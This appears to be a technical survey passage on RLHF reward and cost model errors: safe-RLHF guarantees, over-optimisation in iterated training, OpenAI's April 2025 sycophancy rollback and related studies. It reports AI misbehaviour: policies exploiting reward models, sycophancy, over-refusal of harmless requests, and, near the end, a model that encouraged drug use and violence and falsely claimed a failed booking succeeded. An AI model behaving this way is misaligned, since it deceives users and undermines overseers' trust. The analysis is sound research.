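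No failures in 30 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate close to 10%. If the rate were 10%, 30 straight successes would happen about 4% of the time, and the usual 95% upper limit on the rate is 9.5%. Since every candidate passed, the experiment also never showed the test rejecting an unsafe policy. Ordinary Safe RLHF might have done equally well here, because it met the same threshold in the next experiment.

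That experiment used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 72,000 training examples and 4,000 test prompts. It compared the two methods at five thresholds, with one run of each:

| Limit on average ĉ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF met it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| HC-RLHF met it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

One would expect this pattern from a method with a target below the stated limit. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a single trial can't establish a failure rate. A developer could also give Safe RLHF a margin by setting a lower threshold, but without a test they couldn't know whether the margin was large enough.

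They also had a language model compare the two methods' answers. They call this judge GPT-4, but specify GPT-4o-mini in the appendix. The overall comparison used prompts from safety-related categories, and the other two comparisons used 100 unseen test prompts.

| Base model and criterion | HC-RLHF won | Tied | HC-RLHF lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, overall | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| Llama, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
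| Llama, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen (3 billion), overall | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Qwen (3 billion), helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen (3 billion), harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

The helpfulness advantages are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance. The harmlessness advantages are borderline, with 100 prompts each. The larger gain was in helpfulness, which is odd because a stricter limit on harm shouldn't by itself make answers more helpful. This may be partly because HC-RLHF used a different policy-gradient algorithm from the original Safe RLHF paper.

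When both methods' answers counted as safe, the learned reward model scored HC-RLHF's answer higher 92% of the time for the Qwen model. GPT-4o-mini rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful in 66% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The prompts differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but over-optimisation would produce a gap in this direction.

### A guarantee about the estimate

In both the theorem and the held-out experiment, "unsafe" means that the average of ĉ is above the threshold. The upper bound therefore covers the error from testing a limited number of prompts, but not the error in ĉ.

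Suppose that ĉ underestimates the harm of a candidate's responses by 3 points on average. Their true average harm is 2, so the candidate should fail a limit of zero, but their average ĉ is −1, with a standard deviation of 4. The candidate passes about half the time with 25 test prompts, 89% of the time with 100, and over 99.9% of the time with 400. More test data make the false pass more likely because they make the estimate of average ĉ more precise without reducing ĉ's bias.

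Testing on held-out prompts doesn't remove this bias, because training has already optimised the policy against the cost model that scores the test. If the policy has learned to wrap harmful instructions in warnings, it can do the same on new prompts and get the same low scores.

Chittepu and colleagues trained HC-RLHF's cost model only on comparisons, without the safe-or-harmful labels that Dai and colleagues had used to set the zero point. An average cost below zero therefore has no clear connection with what annotators would call harmless.

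A confidence set over cost models, like the one Zhu and colleagues built for rewards, could account for the limited number of comparisons but not for bias in the labels. A more direct remedy would be to keep the test but replace ĉ with new human labels on the candidate's responses, which would catch harm that ĉ misses as long as the labellers notice it. If they find no harmful response among 45 random ones, the harmful share is below 5% with 90% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% with the same confidence would take 230 random responses, none of them harmful.

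Chittepu and colleagues also assume that prompts come from the same distribution before and after release. They warn that harmful requests might become more common or that users might rephrase them to avoid detection. Suppose harmful requests make up 5% of test prompts, and the policy's answers to them have an average cost of 5, while its other answers average −2. The overall average cost is −1.65. If the share of harmful requests rises to 30%, the average becomes 0.1 and the same policy exceeds a limit of zero.

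Two evaluations of Safe RLHF found very different rates of harm, partly because they used different prompts. Crowdworkers in the original study judged 2.45% of responses harmful, while human evaluators in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* judged 36% harmful. The second study used its own prompts, many of them jailbreaks, which are requests written to get around a model's safety training. The prompts explain only part of the difference, because the second study also trained its own version of the policy and counted any information that could assist harm as unsafe, whatever the user's apparent intent.

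### When the limit is too strict

Overestimating harm is also a problem, because it can teach the policy to refuse harmless requests. Suppose a novelist asks how a character might pick a lock. A full answer has a reward of 4 and a true cost of −1, while a refusal has a reward of −1 and a cost of −4. With λ = 1, subtracting cost from reward gives the answer a total of 5 and the refusal a total of 3. If ĉ assigns the answer a cost of 3 because of its topic, the answer's total falls to 1 and the policy learns to refuse.

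A pessimistic estimate can produce the same result without any bias in ĉ. If few annotators have judged answers about locks, the plausible range of costs is wide, and its upper end may be 3 even if the best estimate is −1. The range for a refusal is usually narrow because refusals are common and similar. Using the upper end therefore favours refusals most on unfamiliar topics.

Inflating every cost by the same amount leaves the ranking of responses unchanged at a given λ, but it acts like lowering the cost threshold. λ then rises until the policy meets the lower threshold, which makes the policy less helpful.

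*Certifiable Safe RLHF* attributes the false alarms described in the first section partly to the ranking loss. It calculates that, with five responses per prompt, the comparisons push the less safe of two safe responses to a cost of about 0.1, which counts as unsafe because it is above zero. But the calculation assumes the safer response's cost stays at −0.9. The model could lower that cost instead, so the example doesn't prove that the loss causes false alarms.

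The paper's measurements are a more serious challenge. On 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, the older cost model flagged all 534 harmful responses, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. The rival cost model, a classifier trained on labels from the same data, missed 8 harmful responses and flagged 22 safe ones.

These figures give the older model an accuracy of 58%, whereas Dai and colleagues reported between 84.5% and 95.6%. The gap is too large to be sampling error. A misplaced cut-off or a mismatch between versions of the model would produce the same pattern of no misses and many false alarms, but the published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

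The study also used XSTest, which contains 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that include alarming words. The older cost model approved 18 of the Safe RLHF policy's responses to the harmless prompts, while human evaluators approved 221. This suggests that the cost model wrongly rejects many responses, but the counts measure verdicts on the responses, not how often the policy refused.

A policy trained with a cost model that exaggerates harm can still give unsafe responses more often than it refuses needlessly. In a separate test with 80 prompts, the researchers generated 10 responses to each and selected one using the reward and cost scores. With Safe RLHF, a human expert judged 76 of the 80 selected responses helpful but only 49 safe. One possible reason is that a cost model that flags almost everything gives little information about which flagged responses are worst.

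The clearest sign of the price of caution comes from the rival method itself. It replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the threshold:

(average of r̂) − λ · max(0, average of ĉ − τ)

The paper proves that, if rewards lie between −R and R, setting λ ≥ R/ε keeps the average within ε of the limit. The proof assumes that the best permitted policy has a non-negative average reward; otherwise, λ must be twice as large. Like HC-RLHF's guarantee, this one applies to ĉ. With λ = 30, all the responses in one test scored as safe, but many had low reward scores, and the paper reports a significant loss of helpfulness. When λ varied between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts still scored as unsafe.

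### Human verdicts on optimised responses

Since a policy can exploit errors in its own cost model, the most useful evidence comes from people who judge the responses after training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports such judgements for every combination of the two cost models and the two training objectives:

| Cost model | Objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
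| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New classifier | Adjustable multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Changing the cost model made more difference than changing the objective, and changing both helped most. However, the test favours the new method because the prompts came from the collection its developers built to train and test their classifier.

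A second comparison roughly tests whether policies exploit the cost models they were trained against. The researchers took responses to 1,000 prompts from each of two policies, scored them with both cost models, and had human experts review those that either model approved. If exploitation were the main source of error, each cost model should wrongly approve more responses from the policy trained against it than from the other policy.

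| Cost model | Harmful share of approved Safe RLHF responses | Harmful share of approved responses from the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 8 of 94 (8.5%) | 13 of 230 (5.7%) |
| New classifier | 72 of 786 (9.2%) | 56 of 898 (6.2%) |

Both cost models wrongly classified a larger share of the Safe RLHF policy's responses as safe. That fits exploitation for the older model but not for the new one. A simpler explanation is that the Safe RLHF policy wrote more harmful responses, so there were more for either model to miss. The table therefore neither confirms nor rules out exploitation, but it does show that humans judged about 6% of the responses the new model classified as safe from its own policy to be harmful. A test based only on the new model's scores would have counted these harmful responses as safe.

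### Limits on the whole distribution and at generation time

Work in 2026 has changed what the limit applies to and when it operates. RAD, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes as a successor to Safe RLHF, constrains the whole distribution of costs through stochastic dominance. In its simplest form, this condition requires that the policy exceed any given cost level no more often than a chosen reference does. The policy with a cost of +20 on 5% of prompts would fail against any reference that rarely produces such costs, however safe the policy's other responses were.

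This addresses the weakness of an average but not an error in ĉ. If the cost model gives a severely harmful response a score of −3, that response never appears in the upper tail of the estimated costs.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues' own method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and applies the limit when it generates answers. With best-of-N, it returns the response with the highest value of

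r̂ − λĉ

To choose λ, LARA uses a small set of calibration prompts and minimises

g(λ) = β · (average over prompts of log E[exp((r̂ − λĉ)/β)]) + λτ

where E is the average over the starting model's responses to a prompt. The slope of g is τ minus the average ĉ of the ideal policy for that λ. As λ rises, this average cost can only stay the same or fall, so a simple search finds the price at which it meets the threshold. The exact result applies to a policy with the exponential form in the section on selection. Best-of-N doesn't sample from exactly that policy, although in the experiments its average cost also met the limit at the calibrated price.

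A second theorem bounds the error in λ, but its constants are very large. Even if r̂ and ĉ lie between −1 and 1, λ is at most 2, and β = 1, getting one term of the bound below 0.1 would take over 600 billion responses per calibration prompt. In any case, the theorem measures error relative to the λ that is best for ĉ, so it provides no protection if ĉ is wrong.

The evaluation used 1,024 prompts from the BeaverTails test set and two judges other than the cost model used for selection. One was a 7-billion-parameter cost model from the Safe RLHF project, used with a matching reward model. This cost model rated best-of-N responses as highly harmful when λ was zero. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the calibrated λ of 0.6 gave a much better balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, and raising λ to 2 reduced helpfulness for little gain in harmlessness. The policy trained with Safe RLHF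 still had the best balance.

The second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave best-of-N responses helpfulness and harmlessness ratings that barely changed across the three values of λ. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues argue that it conflates the two qualities, because its ratings for them had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned reward and cost models. They therefore recommend relying on the learned models.

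The opposite explanation is also plausible. The cost models used for selection and evaluation both learned from labels that the Safe RLHF researchers collected under similar guidelines, so the models may share errors. If LARA selected responses whose harm both models underestimate, the evaluation scores would show an improvement that a more independent judge wouldn't find. Human harm labels on the selected responses could distinguish the two explanations, as they did for the Safe RLHF policies.

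## Going online after cautious offline training

Developers often train a policy in two stages. They first fit it to logged comparisons, with some form of caution, and then let it generate new responses and optimise a learned reward. The usual argument for caution is that a policy that starts the second stage close to familiar responses will exploit the reward model less. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, from June 2026, Subramanyam Sahoo and three co-authors argue that caution can instead lead the policy to exploit the reward model more.

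### Three levels of caution

Sahoo and colleagues used DPO to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on UltraFeedback's general chat comparisons, once for each of three values of DPO's coefficient β. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. They then trained each of the three resulting policies with reinforcement learning on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The reward was the mean score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models trained on resampled versions of the chat comparisons. The true reward was the share of correct final answers, which was never used in training.

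To measure damage, the researchers divided the proxy score and the accuracy by their starting values, then subtracted the accuracy ratio from the proxy ratio. They summed the positive values of this gap over the whole run.

| DPO's β | Cumulative gap | Average disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

They explain the pattern by entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability. In their account, a large β restricts the policy to a narrow set of similar responses. This leaves the optimiser few ways to improve real accuracy. The reward models also disagree about the responses the policy produces, so the optimiser soon finds some that one or two of the three models score too highly.

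### Weak evidence for a paradox

If β had no effect, three cumulative gaps would still be in increasing order one time in six, so an exact test on three points can't produce the p-value below 0.05 that the paper reports. The paper also gives no error bars, although its checklist for future benchmarks includes standard errors over at least three runs.

The measurements don't fit the explanation well either. All three policies had entropy between 0.81 and 0.82 before the online stage, and the most cautious policy's entropy rose slightly online. Its responses were closer to the reward models' training data than those of the other two. Between the middle and the highest β, disagreement rose by 3% while the cumulative gap more than tripled.

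In theory, a larger β can make a policy more varied. If the reference policy gives two answers equally often and one has a reward one point higher, the ideal policy gives that answer 96% of the time with β = 0.31 and 60% of the time with β = 2.38. The paper's appendix derives that entropy rises with β, but then draws the opposite conclusion.

The gap itself is the biggest problem. It was negative for most of the training, which means that accuracy had grown proportionally more than the proxy score, and in the run with the smallest β it reached about −3 million. This may be because the formula divides by the starting accuracy. To avoid dividing by zero when the first batch contains no correct answers, the researchers added a constant of about 0.00000012 to the divisor, so after such a batch an accuracy of 36% gives a ratio of 3 million. The paper doesn't give the accuracies, but if this is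 what happened, the policy got better at mathematics, and its low damage score was an accident of the first batch, because the gap could be positive only when a later batch also had practically no correct answers.

Even an unconfounded result would be weak evidence about pessimism, because DPO's β, like any KL penalty, penalises departures from the reference policy without regard to how much evidence supports them. The online stage also used a KL penalty that grew with β, so runs with different β differed in both stages. The reward models were trained on general chat, so there was little reason to expect their scores to track mathematical accuracy at any β.

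The experiment does address a gap in the theory, though. The guarantees for pessimistic training cover only the policy produced by the offline stage, not what that policy becomes once it starts optimising a different reward model with its own errors.

### New samples without new labels

"Online" training can mean that the policy generates new responses and the old reward model scores them, or that people judge the new responses. The first is much cheaper, and *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that it already has an advantage over purely offline methods such as DPO.

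Song and colleagues compare two coverage conditions, both of which limit the largest value of π(y | x)/π0(y | x) over all responses. Global coverage applies the limit to every possible policy, and local coverage applies it only to policies within a given KL divergence of π0. They prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee reaching the best policy, but that local coverage is enough for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Earlier guarantees for DPO had left open whether it needed global coverage.

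The difference comes from how each method controls distance from π0. KL(π ‖ π0) is an average over the policy's own responses, so measuring it requires sampling from the policy. DPO never samples from the policy, so its training doesn't measure the shift towards unlogged responses described earlier. Song and colleagues show that a DPO policy's KL divergence from π0 can be infinite, although DPO's derivation starts from a KL penalty.

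Global coverage is hopeless for free-form text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers, so the least likely one has a probability of at most 10⁻⁴⁷. A policy that always gives that answer has a ratio of at least 10⁴⁷.

Local coverage can also be poor, because a small KL divergence still allows very large ratios. Song and colleagues acknowledge this, and their result is useful only if the ratio stays reasonably small.

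HyPO trains on the old comparisons with DPO's loss and uses fresh, unlabelled samples to control KL divergence from the reference policy. On Reddit summaries, it beat DPO as judged by GPT-4 and stayed closer to the reference policy. New samples can therefore help even without new labels. But they show only what the policy now produces, and the old reward model may score those outputs wrongly. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs also used fresh samples without new labels, and they still over-optimised.

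### Judging the policy's new responses

The more thorough remedy is to collect new judgements on the current policy's responses, fit a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d), where β is now a constant of the curve and has nothing to do with DPO's coefficient. Suppose that k rounds of labelling divide a total distance d into equal steps. Each round then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k rounds together gain

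d(α − β log d) + β · d · log k

The last term is the gain in gold score from relabelling. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score after one round peaks at 1.79 when d = 4.48. Covering the same distance in four rounds would add 2.48 to that score. At a fixed distance, each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so going from four rounds to eight adds only as much as going from one to two.

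The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues note that it can hold only up to some maximum k. A limit is needed because, if the policy may also move further, the formula puts the peak k times as far away and k times as high, so ten rounds would yield ten times the best possible gain from one. The predicted gain grows this way since each round restarts the curve at its steep beginning, where the curve is known to be wrong.

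Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models, the smaller of which had 70 million parameters. In each of four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The first-round policy over-optimised badly, and its gold score fell below zero at divergences beyond about 200 nats. If the policy restarted from the original model in each round, its fourth-round gold score stayed positive even at large divergences.

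The improvement occurred even when the researchers trained each reward model on only the latest comparisons. The fourth reward model then had no more data than the first, so the improvement must have come from the responses being more relevant. Pooling the comparisons from all four rounds worked better still, presumably because both the relevance and the amount of data matter.

The results agree less well with the formula's assumptions. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Restarting each round from the original model was also the most reliable choice, although it discards the distance that the formula adds up. When each round continued from the last policy, training over-optimised again in the second round, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to falling entropy,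 which leaves the policy's outputs too uniform for it to recover. Blending the last policy's weights with the weights it had started from worked better, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

A better reward model doesn't automatically repair a policy that has learned to exploit a worse one. Developers who relabel also need to keep an earlier version of the policy to return to.

### Stretching the old labels

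New human comparisons are slow and expensive, so several groups have tried to keep the reward model up to date without them. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old comparisons but give more weight to those that resemble the current policy's output. The weight of a comparison is

w = [π(y_w | x) · π(y_l | x)] / [π0(y_w | x) · π0(y_l | x)]

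where π0 generated the logged responses. If the policy has become three times as likely to write each of the two responses, the comparison counts nine times as much.

Weighting can help with some misspecification, as in the first section's example of reward models that assume a straight-line relationship between length and quality. Suppose quality peaks at 300 words. A line fitted to a log of mostly short answers slopes upward. As the policy's answers get longer, the weights shift towards the few long answers in the log, and the fitted line begins to slope downward. Weighting can't make this correction if the log contains no long answers.

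The weights are also unstable, because each is a product of factors for every token in both responses. In their language model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues stabilised the weights by raising them to the power of 0.001. This turns a weight of one million into 1.014, so the correction to the reward model was very mild.

The results are nevertheless good. In three runs of a 1-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries, a gold model preferred the policy's summary to the reference summary 73.6% of the time on average, compared with 62.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the gain probably comes from moving the anchor of the KL penalty, so that the penalty measures distance from the latest policy instead of the original one, rather than from refitting the reward model. In a comparison with one run per method, ordinary reinforcement learning won 59.6% of the time, and moving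 the anchor while keeping the old reward model raised this to 67.5%. Refitting the reward model once raised it to 68.6%, a gain well within the variation between runs, and refitting it twice raised it to 71.7%.

Moving the anchor did better than any of the weaker penalties the researchers tried with the original anchor, although the two changes are similar. Refitting may stop the policy from building on its earlier exploits, because a second reward model trained on almost equally weighted data could make different random errors from the first. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

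Other methods let the reward model learn from the policy's unlabelled responses. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) treats logged responses and the policy's current ones as two domains and adapts the reward model from one to the other during training. In its experiment, this sped up learning and improved the true reward on a separate test set.

A reward model can also track a changing policy by taking the policy's hidden states as input. These are the lists of numbers that the policy computes while it processes a response. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) present a method (R2M) that does this. At every training step, R2M updates the final part of the reward model, which combines the hidden states with the text and produces the score. R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, by 5.2% to 8.0% over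 ordinary reinforcement learning, or by 2.9% to 6.1% after correcting for length.

However, the update uses no outside judgement. From each group of responses to a prompt, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring ones and trains the reward model to prefer the higher-scoring one. If the reward model gives a bad answer 3 points and a good one 1 point, this training pushes the two scores further apart. An additional loss term makes the scores within a group more distinct, which increases the reward model's confidence whether or not it is right. The benchmark results suggest that the hidden states carry information that improves the ranking, but the update cannot detect a reversed ranking because it learns from that same ranking.

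### Errors that survive relabelling

Human labels on the policy's latest responses do bring in outside evidence, but retraining on them can still go wrong. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the policy chooses the data for its next reward model. They derive what a policy would maximise if its training took this into account:

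r̂(x, y) + g · I(x, y)

Here I(x, y) is the change in the reward model's weights if response y counted slightly more in its training data, and g is the direction of weight change that would raise the policy's average score. The second term measures how feedback on this response would change the policy's future rewards. If r̂ overrates a response and the labels are accurate, feedback will usually lower the scores of that response and similar ones, so the term is negative and discourages the policy from exploiting the error.

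Ordinary training omits this term. It optimises against the current reward model and then retrains on the resulting outputs. This can lead to a failure that Gauthier and colleagues call alignment collapse, in which the policy produces bad responses with high scores and feedback on those responses reinforces the errors. In their small-scale tests, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. For example, the straight line for length cannot peak at 300 words, however many new labels it is fitted to. Refitting it to long answers alone reverses its slope and pushes the policy towards very short answers.

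Their remedy adds an approximation of the missing term to the policy's training, and they report that it prevented collapse in simulations and with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The derivation assumes that the reward model's training has a single best solution, which is not generally true of neural networks. It also assumes that each reward model is trained only on the latest policy's responses. Pooling old and new comparisons, which worked best for Wolf and colleagues, should weaken the loop.

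Foresight can also be harmful, because the formula gives a bonus to any response whose feedback will raise future scores, even if the increase is unwarranted. If annotators are biased, a foresighted policy would be rewarded for producing the responses that best exploit their bias, since the resulting feedback would train the next reward model to give higher scores.

Relabelling can't fix the bias. Annotators who prefer flattering answers will prefer them again in the second round, and the new reward model will learn that preference from more relevant examples. Even with unbiased labels, part of the proxy's gain comes from selecting for ordinary noise rather than better answers, and new rounds don't recover that loss. Gao and colleagues attribute it to α, which relabelling leaves unchanged.

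### The price of labelling harm

Labelling a bad answer for a reward model takes an annotator's time, but labelling a harm for a cost model may require someone to cause that harm first.

Harmful examples also become scarcer as training succeeds. At the rates of harm in the original Safe RLHF study, collecting 100 harmful examples takes about 190 judgements of the starting model's responses, but about 4,100 after three rounds of training. If only one response in 1,000 were harmful, it would take 100,000 judgements. The remaining failures are the ones that the current cost model misses, so developers can't use its scores to find them with fewer judgements.

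They could instead search for responses whose estimated cost is most uncertain. This is a sensible way to learn about rewards quickly, and the worst result is usually a poor answer. For harm, however, it means generating the responses that a pessimistic limit is meant to prevent. An annotator has to read them, and for a question about weapons or poisons, only a specialist may be able to tell whether the instructions would work. If the labels come from users after release, a user receives the harmful answer before anyone can label it.

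Developers can avoid that last problem by exploring in closed tests while a pessimistic limit restricts what users see. The new labels then come from prompts that testers thought of, so they may reduce uncertainty about those prompts but not about the ones users write.

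## User approval as a reward: the ChatGPT update of April 2025

Chatbot users also label answers when they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. These labels cost almost nothing, arrive in large numbers and apply to answers the current policy actually gives. They therefore largely avoid two of the three sources of error described in the first section, too little data and data from the wrong region, but they can still miss what developers intended, which is the third. In April 2025, OpenAI used such labels to help train an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too agreeable.

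### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, it had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring an earlier version of the model on Monday. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In a milder example from the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

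The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals OpenAI already used in reinforcement learning.

Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts. OpenAI also ran a live A/B test, and the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were more likely to come back every day.

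OpenAI reports that some expert testers found the model slightly "off" but did not explicitly flag sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. However, three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against good test results, and it relied on the results.

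### Known facts and suspected causes

OpenAI is less certain about the cause than about what it added to the training and what its tests showed. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter account, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's "early assessment" in the second account is that several changes may have contributed in combination, and that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

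Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion from inside the company, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Retraining the model without the new signal and comparing the two versions would test this directly, but OpenAI reports no such comparison in either of its accounts. It also doesn't give the signal's weight or any measurement of sycophancy before and after the update. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and according to the newspaper these included the version that OpenAI restored. The signal added in April therefore can't explain all of ChatGPT's sycophancy.

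Changes that each looked harmless could plausibly have done damage together. Suppose the existing rewards favour a candid answer over a flattering one by 0.5 points, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.2. The candid answer still scores higher after any one or two of the changes, but after all three the flattering answer scores higher by 0.1. Testing each change separately would not reveal this.

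### A precise estimate of the wrong quantity

Suppose that users approve of 72% of candid answers and 80% of flattering ones. Flattery leads some users into bad decisions, and this harm averages 0.30 per flattering answer on the same scale. The average true value is then 0.50 for a flattering answer and 0.72 for a candid one. The log contains a million ratings of candid answers. This table gives the two-sided 95% range for approval of flattering answers, calculated with Hoeffding's inequality, and shows which style has the higher lower bound.

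| Ratings of flattering answers | Range for approval | Includes the true value, 0.50 | Pessimistic choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 to 1.00 | Yes | Candid |
| 100 | 0.66 to 0.94 | No | Candid |
| 1,000 | 0.76 to 0.84 | No | Flattering |
| 1,000,000 | 0.799 to 0.801 | No | Flattering |

Every range in the table is a correct range for approval. But the pessimistic rule chooses correctly only while flattering answers have few ratings. More data make the decision worse here, because the rule switches to the wrong choice at about 280 ratings.

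The other warning signs in earlier sections fail too. Once a flattering model is in use, flattering answers are common in the log, so the data cover them well. The members of an ensemble trained on the same votes would all predict that users like them.

A live test can catch the kind of over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, where the predicted score rises while the judge's score falls. But OpenAI based its live tests on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These tests measured nearly the same thing as the new reward signal, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on both the tests and the reward.

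### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Meta has published figures of a kind missing from OpenAI's accounts. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the company's chatbot would respond to a message with a heart. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages. The training data had a million examples, with hearts oversampled to 10%. They then trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with reward weights of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts.

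The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in live tests. When Meta tested the new models on at least a million prompts each, hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and by 28% with the higher one.

But scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The model's tone became bubblier, and too much optimisation produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Han and colleagues say gains of up to 28% are compatible with maintaining helpfulness and safety, but the version with the 28% gain lost the most helpfulness. They had also noticed that the heart model sometimes penalised justified refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

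### Approval of conversations that mislead

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in cases more serious than hearts and sign-offs. They used a language model to classify over 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. Users gave all three kinds a thumbs-up more often than average.

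Ratings were also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief because of the conversation. They were well below average when the conversation had distorted users' actions or value judgements, and in those cases users often expressed regret. User ratings therefore reflect some harm, but mainly harm that users notice.

The study shows that approval is a poor way to screen for the harmful parts of a conversation, but it doesn't prove that those parts earned the approval. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated more candid replies. Sharma and colleagues also point out that some people may want to defer to a chatbot.

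### From a tilt in the votes to an agreeable policy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when votes favour agreement with a user's false belief. They assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them, which removes ordinary estimation error. Consider all pairs in which one response agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it, and define

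B = the average, over these pairs, of log(P(agreeing response wins) / P(correcting response wins))

If the votes follow the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing responses get a higher average reward exactly when B is positive, and the gap equals B. Agreeing responses can win most comparisons and still get a lower average reward. If they get 60% of the votes in nine pairs but only 1% in a tenth, B is about −0.09, because the negative log-odds in the tenth pair are larger in magnitude than the positive log-odds in the other nine combined.

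If agreement wins 60% of the votes in every pair, B is log 1.5, or about 0.41. When the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, the best policy under a KL penalty agrees 36% of the time with β = 0.5 and 94% of the time with β = 0.1.

To see how common such tilts are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling chose agreeing responses more often on those prompts and less often on the rest.

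*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that sycophancy is a structural feature of training on preferences, which no amount of preference data can remove. The paper is right that more votes with the same bias wouldn't remove it. But the result for the other prompts matters here, because if correction scores higher on most prompts, the bias isn't inevitable, and collecting votes differently might reduce it.

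Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, since people may favour answers that match their own beliefs. Thumbs ratings always come from the person who wrote the prompt, while paid annotators usually judge answers to someone else's.

Feedback may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an earlier study found it in models that had only been pretrained, although a later check on OpenAI's base models did not reproduce this.

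### Flattering only the people who reward it

Six months before the ChatGPT update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what training on thumbs ratings could do in the worst case. They took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already had safety training and repeatedly trained it on feedback from users simulated by other language models. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in therapy-like conversations when users wanted that encouragement. In another setting, where a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

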